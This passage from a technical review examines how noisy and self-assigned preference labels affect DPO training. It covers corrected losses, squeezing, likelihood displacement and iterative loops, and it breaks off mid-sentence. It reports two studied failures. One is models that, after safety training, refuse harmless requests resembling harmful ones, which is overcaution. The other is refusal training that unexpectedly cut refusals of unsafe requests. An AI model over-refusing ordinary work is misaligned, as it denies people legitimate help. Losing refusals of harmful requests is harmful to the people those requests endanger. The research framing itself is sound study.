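| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With no added label flips, ordinary DPO improved in every round, from 58.2% to 63.9%. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it peaked in round 2 and then declined. Label noise that seems to do little harm after one round can therefore reduce performance much more by the third.

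The modified method's advantage in round 3 was 5.7 points with 30% of labels flipped and 6.9 points with none, so the method seems to provide a better reference model in general, without any special tolerance for wrong labels. The learned weights also needed a term that discourages relying on a single model. Without that term, the round-3 win rate with 10% noise was 63.0%, compared with 68.4% at the best setting.

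In this experiment, an error in one round did not make the same label more likely to be wrong in the next, because the reward model stayed fixed and the flips were new each time. Wrong labels affected later rounds only through the policy and the reference model, whereas in a self-labelled loop they also affect them through the judge.

### Two ways to change the loss

Developers can change the loss to allow for wrong labels instead of removing them. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses two such changes. Let $m$ be the margin of a pair as labelled and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ its DPO loss. With the opposite label, its loss would be $\ell(-m)$.

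Label smoothing mixes the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, so the best margin is

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

or about 1.39 for $\varepsilon=0.2$. Training pulls the margin back if it goes higher. Plain DPO has no such limit for a pair that always appears with the same label.

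Smoothing lowers the model's confidence in every label, including the correct ones, but does not undo the noise. As in the earlier example, plain DPO already settles at a margin of 1.39 when 20% of a repeated pair's labels are flipped. Smoothing has the same average effect as then flipping each of those labels with 20% probability, which brings the combined flip rate to 32% and lowers the margin to 0.75.

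To correct for the noise, we can look for a loss $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$ whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. This requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad \varepsilon a+(1-\varepsilon)b=0,$$

and the solution is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(-m).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.2$, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The gradient weights show that the two changes have opposite effects on the size of a training step.

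| Loss, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Gradient weight | At $m=-2$ | At $m=0$ | At $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing | $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Unbiased correction | $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The unbiased correction adds the same amount to the push from every pair, whether its label is right or wrong. Because most labels are correct, these additions produce a net push towards the better answers that exactly replaces the push lost to flipped labels.

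The correction breaks down as the flip rate approaches one half. At 45%, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so the useful signal is a small difference between large terms. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best one is at most on the order of $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters in a simplified policy. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore requires about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 100 times as many at 45%.

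Both losses assume that every pair has the same probability of a flipped label, and both need a value for that probability. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. A developer who tunes it on trusted labels brings an external signal into the loop.

### How the corrected losses perform

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared these losses with their own, called UDPO. Apart from a constant, UDPO equals

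$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which trains the model to predict the noisy label, errors included. Its gradient fades when the model strongly disagrees with a label, whereas DPO takes its largest steps there. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same expression and set it aside because its average over flips differs from the clean loss.

The table gives win rates for Llama-3.2-3B against the model before preference training, with GPT-5 as the judge. TL;DR is a dataset of summaries. The original labels already contain errors, so "0%" means only that the researchers added no more.

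| Loss | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 40% flipped | TL;DR, 0% flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Unbiased correction | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Dr.DPO applies distributionally robust optimization, which protects against training data that differ from the data developers care about. Label smoothing was little better than plain DPO at high noise, and its average over all settings was 0.7 points lower for Llama and 2.3 points lower for Qwen-3-1.7B.

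The other three losses did much better, but noise tolerance does not explain all of their lead. On TL;DR, the unbiased correction was 13.7 points ahead of plain DPO even before any flips were added. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to errors in the original labels. But a squared-error variant of DPO with no noise correction did just as well in that setting, at 86.5%, so part of the lead probably comes from other differences in how the losses train the model. The drop in score after adding 40% flips is a cleaner test of noise tolerance. Plain DPO dropped about 16 points on each dataset, compared with 3.6 and 8.6 for the unbiased correction.

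According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, label smoothing and the unbiased correction can do worse than plain DPO when the assumed flip rate is wrong. They prove that UDPO still has the right optimum if its assumed rate is too high. The result also holds when flip rates vary from pair to pair, as long as the assumed rate is no lower than the highest of them. But the assumed rate must stay below one half, so the guarantee does not cover a kind of question on which most labels are wrong.

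### Flips that depend on length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a more realistic pattern of errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH after flipping labels either at random or by answer length, with the length-based flips favouring shorter answers. The table gives the share of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | Plain DPO, flips by length | Dr.DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
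|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

For plain DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that only the noise rate matters, at least for errors that follow a visible feature. A model can learn "shorter is better" from a minority of the pairs because the shorter response is labeled as preferred in all of them.

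Dr.DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips, but it fell below plain DPO once 20% of labels were flipped according to length, and at 40% it did worse than guessing. A loss that tolerates random errors can therefore be a poor choice for systematic ones. Gaps of a few points may be due to chance, because the results do not fall steadily as more labels are flipped. For example, plain DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped according to length than with 10%.

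Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, tests how fragile each pair's margin is. At each step, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most. GAPO performed best against length-dependent flips at rates of 10% to 30%, but only matched plain DPO at 40%.

GAPO's weights separate right from wrong labels only slightly. In a run with 20% of labels flipped at random, wrongly labelled pairs had on average 16.9% less weight than the others after the first pass over the data, which lowered their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% had flipped labels, so most of these pairs were labelled correctly. Cho and colleagues themselves warn against treating the weights as a noise detector.

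### Spread Preference Annotation

The experiments described so far use labels from people or a separate reward model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), by contrast, in *Spread Preference Annotation*, built noise handling into a loop in which the model labels its own answers. They first trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, then ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

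In Spread Preference Annotation, the model writes two answers per prompt and marks the one with the higher implicit reward as chosen. The method always measures this reward against the model from before any preference training, so the label reflects everything that training has changed. DICE uses a similar rule but measures the reward against the previous round's reference.

In each round, the method finds the 10% of pairs whose labels the model being trained is least confident in, and smooths those labels with $\varepsilon=0.1$. It starts doing this only after a fifth of the training steps, because every pair has a margin of zero at the start of a round.

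Kim, Lee and colleagues saw a weakness in this check, since the model that looks for errors comes from the model that made them. Their remedy is a separate detector, which imitates a model that has trained further. It extrapolates from the scores (logits) that the reference and the current model give each possible next token:

$$h_{\text{detector}}=(1+\lambda)\,h_\theta-\lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}.$$

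The detector is less separate than it sounds. Converting these scores to probabilities gives each answer $y$ the log-ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{detector}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=(1+\lambda)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\sum_t\log Z_t,$$

where each $Z_t$ makes the probabilities of the next token add up to one. Without the last term, the detector would multiply every margin by the same factor and flag exactly the same pairs as the current model. It has no information about the answers that the two existing models lack.

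The ablation on AlpacaEval 2 shows how much each part contributed.

| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Three self-labelled rounds, no noise handling | 19.9% | 14.4% |
| With smoothing of doubtful pairs | 19.9% | 14.7% |
| With smoothing and the separate detector | 21.1% | 15.4% |

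About 85% of the length-controlled gain over the 2,000-pair model came without any noise handling. Smoothing and the detector together added one point. When Kim, Lee and colleagues repeated two rounds of training with different samples of labelled pairs, the result ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%, so a one-point difference could be due to chance. The small effect is unsurprising because, at a margin of zero, smoothing lowers a flagged pair's gradient weight only from 0.5 to 0.4, and it applies to only a tenth of the pairs.

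The labelling rule had a larger effect. Without noise handling, the second round reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% when rewards were measured against the original model, 13.7% when they were measured against the previous one, and 12.8% when labels were based on plain probability. Labels from PairRM, a separate reward model, gave 13.6%.

The method also helped more when it started with more labelled pairs. After two rounds, it improved on ordinary DPO by 2.5 points when starting from 0.8% of the UltraFeedback labels, and by 7.2 points when starting from 10%. Better initial labels seem to give the loop a better preference to build on. With no labelled pairs, an instruction-tuned Mistral model still improved from 10.1% to 11.6%, using the base model as the reference for its implicit rewards.

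### CREAM: agreement between successive models

In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), the amount of smoothing depends on whether successive models agree. The current model and the one from the previous round both rank the sampled answers by implicit reward. Where the rankings conflict, the answers may be too close in quality to give a reliable label. The method adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's preference between the two answers towards 50:50:

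$$\ell(m)+\lambda\,[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)].$$

Dividing by $1+2\lambda$ turns this into label smoothing with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1/3$, for example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the best margin is again 1.39. As $\lambda$ grows, $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, where the pair no longer trains the model to prefer either response. When agreement is high, training stays close to plain DPO.

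Wang, He and colleagues report that this improved both the consistency of the rewards and the model's performance. They also prove that the unregularised loop converges. Labelling a pair by the model's current preference and training on that label both lower the loss, so it keeps falling towards a limit. The proof does not require the labels to be correct, so a loop that keeps confirming a mistake also converges.

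Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that a label is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each model labels 20% of pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and only 6% of the agreed labels are wrong. If a shared bias causes three quarters of each model's errors and the rest are independent, they agree on 91% of pairs, and 17% of the agreed labels are wrong. The shared-bias case is probably closer to practice, because successive models in a loop share most of their training.

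### Errors that the next round repeats

None of these experiments lets the errors in one round determine the errors in the next. A calculation shows why the results for random flips may not carry over to a model's own labels. Suppose a model answers 100 types of question. On 90 of them, 10% of its labels are wrong, and on the other ten, 80% are wrong. The average flip rate is 17%, well within the range that the corrected losses tolerate. Suppose also that the developers know this average and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.17, and that the model learns each type separately. The table gives the margin in favour of the better answer once training has settled.

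| Loss | 90 types with 10% wrong labels | 10 types with 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.20 | −1.39 |
| Label smoothing | 1.17 | −0.84 |
| Unbiased correction | grows without limit | −3.04 |

With all three losses, the model learns the wrong preference on the ten difficult types. Label smoothing weakens that preference, while the unbiased correction more than doubles its margin because it treats the majority label as true and the minority label as noise. UDPO settles at the same margins as the unbiased correction.

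A loss could avoid this if it took into account which labels are doubtful. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a loss that uses a separate flip probability for each pair. The loss ignores a pair if this probability is one half, and trains towards the opposite label if the probability is higher and the model is uncertain. This would help with the ten difficult types if the estimates were accurate. But an estimate based on the model's own confidence would probably be too low, since the model prefers the wrong answers there.

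Now suppose the trained model labels the next round, marking the answer with the higher margin as chosen. Every label is now correct on the 90 easier types and wrong on the other ten. The average flip rate has fallen from 17% to 10%, but later models that keep these preferences will agree on every pair, including the mislabeled ones.

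## Training-dynamics studies: does learning from one pair change the answers to others?

Every training step changes parameters that all of a model's answers depend on, so training on one type of question can change the answers to others. If correct labels on easy questions also improve the answers to hard ones, training a model on its own labels could correct some of its mistakes. But wrong labels could also worsen its answers to questions that were labelled correctly.

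Researchers can't use the loss on the trained pairs to distinguish these outcomes from each other or from memorization, in which training changes only the probabilities of the answers in those pairs. They therefore track the probabilities of answers that do not occur in the training data. If the model is only memorizing, those probabilities hardly change.

### One training step and two examples

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how one training step on example A changes the model's prediction on example B. The simplest case has answers that are one token long. For each prompt, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities $\pi$. Let $J_A$ be the matrix of derivatives of A's logits with respect to the parameters, and let $g_A$ be the gradient of A's loss with respect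 to those logits. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,J_A^\top g_A.$$

To first order, this changes B's logits by $J_B\,\Delta\theta$. The softmax converts that into a change in log-probabilities:

$$\Delta\log\pi_B\;\approx\;-\eta\;\underbrace{(I-\mathbf 1\pi_B^\top)}_{\text{softmax term}}\;\underbrace{J_BJ_A^\top}_{\text{kernel }K_{BA}}\;\underbrace{g_A}_{\text{loss gradient}}.$$

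The loss gradient sets the direction and strength of the step. In ordinary training on a correct token, it equals the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry, so it shrinks as the model learns the answer. The kernel measures how much the two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is near zero, the model's predictions for B barely change. The softmax term subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change, so a token gains probability only if its own logit change is greater than that average.

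In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, a training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. The step has little effect on digits that look different.

For longer answers, the formula applies to each token in turn, given the prompt and the tokens before it. DPO adds one term for the chosen answer and one with the opposite sign for the rejected answer. The same calculation gives a simpler formula for the margin $m_B$ of one pair after a step on another:

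$$\Delta m_B\approx\eta\,\sigma(-m_A)\,k_{BA},\qquad k_{BA}=\nabla_\theta m_B\cdot\nabla_\theta m_A.$$

This formula shows when transfer could correct a wrong label. Suppose pair B has the wrong label, 20 other pairs have correct ones, and all 21 pairs have margins of zero. B's own label lowers its margin by one unit. If each other pair's overlap with B is 10% of B's overlap with itself, the 20 pairs together raise B's margin by two units, and the model learns the right order despite the label. If the overlap is only 3%, they raise it by 0.6 units, and the model learns the wrong order. If most of the 20 labels are also wrong, they reinforce the error.

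Computing the kernel directly is impractical. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, $J_A$ alone has about $10^{15}$ entries. Ren and Sutherland instead estimate the kernel's size from the change it produces:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\log\pi_B\rVert^2}{\lVert I-\mathbf 1\pi_B^\top\rVert^2\,\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\le\eta^2\lVert K_{BA}\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Everything on the left comes from the model's predicted probabilities. The result is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't prove that two examples are unrelated. It also gives no direction, which is why they separately record whether the log-probabilities rose or fell on average.

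### Tracking answers outside the training data

To test this account, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they took measurements every 25 updates on up to 14 kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers, answers to other questions, random sentences and shuffled words.

They first ran supervised training on the chosen answers alone. Rephrasings of a chosen answer became more likely at first and then less likely. This fits the formula. The gradient shrinks as the model learns the chosen answer, but probabilities must still sum to one, which keeps pushing other answers down. Shuffled words, which have little in common with ordinary text, lost probability throughout.

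In one clearly unwanted kind of transfer, the chosen answer to one training question became steadily more likely as an answer to a different question, although the model never saw that question and answer together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from another.

With DPO, the preference carried over to rephrasings that were not in the training data. Rephrasings of the chosen answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones. But nearly all the tracked answers lost probability, including the chosen ones, so other answers must have gained it.

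### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace much of this loss to a "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, the model's most likely answer becomes more likely and many of the others become less likely.

Take four possible one-token answers with probabilities $p$ of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A unit step against answer $y$ changes the logits by

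$$z_i\leftarrow z_i+p_i-\mathbf 1[i=y].$$

If the fourth answer is rejected, its logit falls by 0.98. The first answer's logit rises by 0.60, the second's by 0.30 and the third's by 0.08. The table compares this with a step against the most likely answer and a step on a full pair.

| Answer | Before | Fourth pushed down | First pushed down | Second chosen over fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
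| Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Pushing down the fourth answer frees only 0.015 of probability, but the first answer gains almost 0.09. Most of that gain comes from the second and third answers, which no label marked as worse. If the second answer is the correct one, a correct label against the fourth has made the correct answer less likely. Pushing down the most likely answer has a milder side effect, since all the other answers gain probability.

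In the last column, the chosen answer gains probability because the $p_i$ terms from the two halves of the pair cancel, which happens only if both answers have the same context. In longer answers, the contexts differ after the first token where the answers diverge. From then on, the push against the rejected answer can squeeze probability without the chosen answer offsetting it.

Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this for a model in which only the final layer learns. Training against one answer always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other answer. In their language-model experiments, they tracked the most probable token at each position along the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. These tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and a model that concentrates probability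 on them tends to repeat itself.

A model trained on its own preference pairs is partly protected from squeezing because it samples the rejected answers itself, and these are usually more probable under the model than text from another source. The protection is weaker if the labelling rule rejects the rarest answer, as a vote count does, or if training repeats the same pairs until their rejected answers become unlikely. Ren and Sutherland warn that squeezing amplifies a model's existing biases and could do more damage over repeated self-rewarding rounds, but they did not test this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process images and text to "easy" rejected answers, for which DPO doesn't shrink the gradient enough.

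Their remedy is to train the model on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. After four passes of DPO, this model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary version when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude did.

### When the chosen answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. This does little harm if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but it is serious if the probability moves to an answer with the opposite meaning.

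Razin and colleagues found that training can make the preferred answer less likely even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Wrong labels, long answers and conflicting examples cannot explain this, because the training data contained none of them.

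Their explanation is geometric. Before choosing a token, the model has an internal vector for the text so far, and it computes each token's logit by comparing that vector with a fixed-length vector for the token. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose one coordinate runs from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". A unit move changes the three logits by −3, −2 and +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains far more. (The step also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which this example leaves out.)

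For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the internal vectors at all positions in the chosen answer, $H_w$, and in the rejected one, $H_l$. Their similarity score, CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in low-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other did not predict the effect.

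High-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Some self-labelling methods, such as the length rule in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, deliberately create such pairs to keep answers from getting longer. That rule might increase displacement, though these experiments did not test it.

The test closest to a self-labelled loop used unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each request, and a separate judge model preferred refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. One round of DPO cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse. Gemma-2B's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on test requests that were not in the training set.

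Better labels would not have prevented this. A second model, PairRM, had chosen the better of two refusals, and choosing at random gave similar results. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a loss term that directly favours the chosen answer also raised the rate, but by less. Self-labelled loops could run into the same problem, because a model's samples tend to become more alike with training.

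### A gate on the rejected answer

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested a remedy that weakens the push against a rejected answer once it is already unlikely. Let $s$ be the rejected answer's average probability per token, calculated as a geometric mean. The method multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big).$$

The gate $g$ is about 0.99 when $s=0.2$, 0.5 when $s=0.1$ and 0.02 when $s=0.02$. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

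The table gives changes in total log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH. "Other answers" are answers unrelated to the pair. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a different method from Garg and colleagues' IPO, trains the model toward a fixed margin. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed targets.

| Training | Margin | Chosen answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
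| DPO after training on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Identity preference optimization | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.9 makes a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely, or about 11% less likely per token if the answer has 100 tokens. DPO has by far the largest margin in the table but also does the most damage to other answers, so margins alone are a poor measure of what a model has learned. Training on both answers first, which improved win rates in Ren and Sutherland's work, did not stop the chosen answers from losing probability in this experiment.

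The gate raised the probability of chosen answers in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though Cal-DPO came close without one. Ordinary DPO does not always make chosen answers much less likely. LLaMA-7B showed a fall of only 0.06 on HH and a rise of 1.13 on UltraFeedback.

There is less evidence that gating produces better answers. Two language models judged the gated versions better in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi used standard preference datasets, not self-labelled pairs. In a self-labelled loop, the gate might limit the harm when a rare correct answer is labelled as rejected, since training would lower that answer's probability less, but it would not make the answer more likely.

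### Transfer between a model's own preferences

In *ContraSolver*, Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) looked for transfer among a model's own labels. They had a model compare several of its answers to a prompt in pairs, and searched for contradictions. For example, the model might prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with 90% confidence, 2 to 3 with 80%, and 3 to 1 with 60%. At least one of these preferences must be wrong if the answers have a true order.

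*ContraSolver* treats the least confident preference in such a cycle as the mistake. It leaves that pair out and trains with DPO on the more confident ones, here 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. If the model then prefers 1 to 3, training has changed a preference that was not among the training pairs.

After training, contradictions appeared on fewer prompts in all four tasks. For Vicuna-7B, the share of prompts with contradictions fell from 30.6% to 18.9% on safety prompts and from 26.6% to 15.3% on general instructions. For Llama-2-7B-chat, it fell by two to three percentage points on each task. These contradictions arise only when a model compares answers directly, because scoring each answer separately always produces a consistent order. Training the model to write some answers rather than others therefore seems to have changed its judgments of answers too.

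Zhang, Yin and Wan suggest that confident pairs teach the model something that corrects its earlier mistakes, but their measurements don't establish this. Reversing a correct preference can remove a contradiction, just as reversing a wrong one can. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would have no contradictions, even when that answer is worse. They also measured contradictions on the training prompts, using the same answers they had built the pairs from.

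Results on new prompts are more informative about transfer. In one task, Llama had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Its success rate rose from 52.7% to 87.2%, but training on randomly selected self-labelled pairs also raised it, to 79.5%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on resolving contradictions. A general shift towards positive language could have produced it without the model correcting its judgement of any particular answer.

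### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

A general shift can also do harm. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied models that, after learning to refuse harmful requests, also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, two of the models refused more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest refused 75%, but all three also refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes.

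The two refusal rates rose together during training. One model's probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, although it still answered such requests.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel between 25 harmful requests, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. They used only the first token of each answer, which largely determines whether a model refuses, and divided each kernel's size by the size of an example's kernel with itself. The overlap between harmful requests and look-alikes stayed high throughout training, so learning to refuse harmful requests also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

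Lu and colleagues then tried to reduce this overlap by adding a stage before safety training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, while keeping the later layers fixed. They report that the model then refused fewer harmless requests and still refused harmful ones. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation between two refusal rates. But the 250 look-alikes came from XSTest, one of their five tests of excessive refusal, so success on that test could reflect memorization.

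This study used supervised training on refusals that GPT-4o wrote, not preference pairs. The kernel works the same way for both kinds of training, so an error could spread in the same way in a self-labelled loop. A judge that wrongly rejects answers to one kind of question could make the model avoid related questions, even where the judge's labels were correct.

### A diagnostic for self-labelled training

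These experiments suggest a way to check what a self-labelled loop has learned. Before training, developers choose four groups of pairs: some that the model will train on, paraphrases of those, pairs on new prompts of the same kind, and pairs on unrelated prompts. They then track each group's margin during training. They should always compare against the model from before the first round, because many loops reset the reference each round.

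The first two groups use the loop's own labels, which show whether the model learned what it was taught. The other two need labels from people or an answer key. These labels should serve only to measure the result, not to decide when to stop.

| Trained pairs | Paraphrases | New prompts, same kind | Unrelated prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | No change | The model memorized the wording |
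| Rises | Rises | No change | No change | It learned about these answers but not about new questions |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | No change | It learned something useful about this kind of question |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | No change | It learned a wrong rule, or one that fails on new questions |
| Rises | Rises | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | It changed something general, such as length, tone or willingness to answer |

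For self-labelling, the most important result is whether training raises the margins of pairs the starting model ranked incorrectly, as it should if the loop corrects itself. An average over all pairs on new prompts can hide this, so the correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs need to be measured separately. If the starting model ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, and training raises their margins by 0.4 but lowers those of the other 20% by 0.4, the average rises by 0.24. This looks like useful transfer, but the model has become more confident in its mistakes.

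Developers should also record the probability of the chosen answers, since the margin can grow even when displacement lowers that probability. A second run with random labels on the same answers would show how much of any change comes from the labels.

If one model writes all the paraphrases, a rising margin may partly reflect that model's style. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one text by ChatGPT strongly affected the probabilities of other texts by ChatGPT, even when their meanings differed. They used two types of paraphrase, one that kept the meaning but changed the form, and another that kept the form but changed the meaning. In supervised training, the paraphrases that kept the form usually had the higher probability, which suggests that the model may have learned form more than meaning.

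None of these studies made the full comparison on pairs that a model had both written and labelled. Ren and Sutherland tracked the widest range of answers, but their pairs came from existing datasets. Razin and colleagues used the model's own answers with another model's labels. Zhang, Yin and Wan used self-assigned labels but did not check the changed preferences against correct ones. The comparison is difficult in practice partly because the training answers change every round, so a fixed set of test answers may no longer resemble what the model would write. Ren and Sutherland left this problem for future work. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to GRPO, which also uses new answers at every step, and derives a score meant to identify harmful tokens before an update.

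### Limits of the one-step formula

The formula describes one small step of plain gradient descent and ignores terms proportional to $\eta^2$. Most language-model training instead uses optimizers that rescale the gradient for each parameter. Predicting the result of thousands of steps also requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the ranking of examples by overlap stays fairly stable. They confirmed this directly for handwritten digits, but for language models their only evidence was their lower bound.

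The assumption can fail when a model learns a new distinction. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) follows a network as it learns a hierarchy of categories. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, examples of dogs helped it learn about sparrows. When it began to separate mammals from birds, the same examples hindered that learning. A kernel measured early in training would have predicted the wrong direction of transfer later.

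The theory behind CHES assumes that training can adjust the internal vector for each piece of text independently, so it leaves out most of the sharing between prompts that occurs inside a real network. It is therefore better at explaining how two answers to one prompt interact than how training on one prompt affects answers to others.

All of these analyses also assume fixed labels. In a self-labelled loop, a training step on pair A can change the label the model assigns to pair B in the next round, which reverses the direction of B's training step. Small transfers can then reinforce one another from round to round, and if enough of them push in the same direction, the model can end up giving the same answer to many different problems.

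## Long training runs that plateau or collapse

Most trials of self-labelled preference pairs stop within four rounds, which may be too soon to show a decline like the one in Chen and colleagues' third round. Researchers have since run similar loops for up to 15 rounds, or for a thousand or more training steps. Most of these runs improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. (A step is one update on a batch of questions. A round of DPO contains many updates, so the two counts are not comparable.)

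### Chosen and rejected answers that grow alike

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran Yuan and colleagues' loop for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers in each round, and the gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

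Their explanation is a bound on the part of the DPO gradient that gives a training step its direction:

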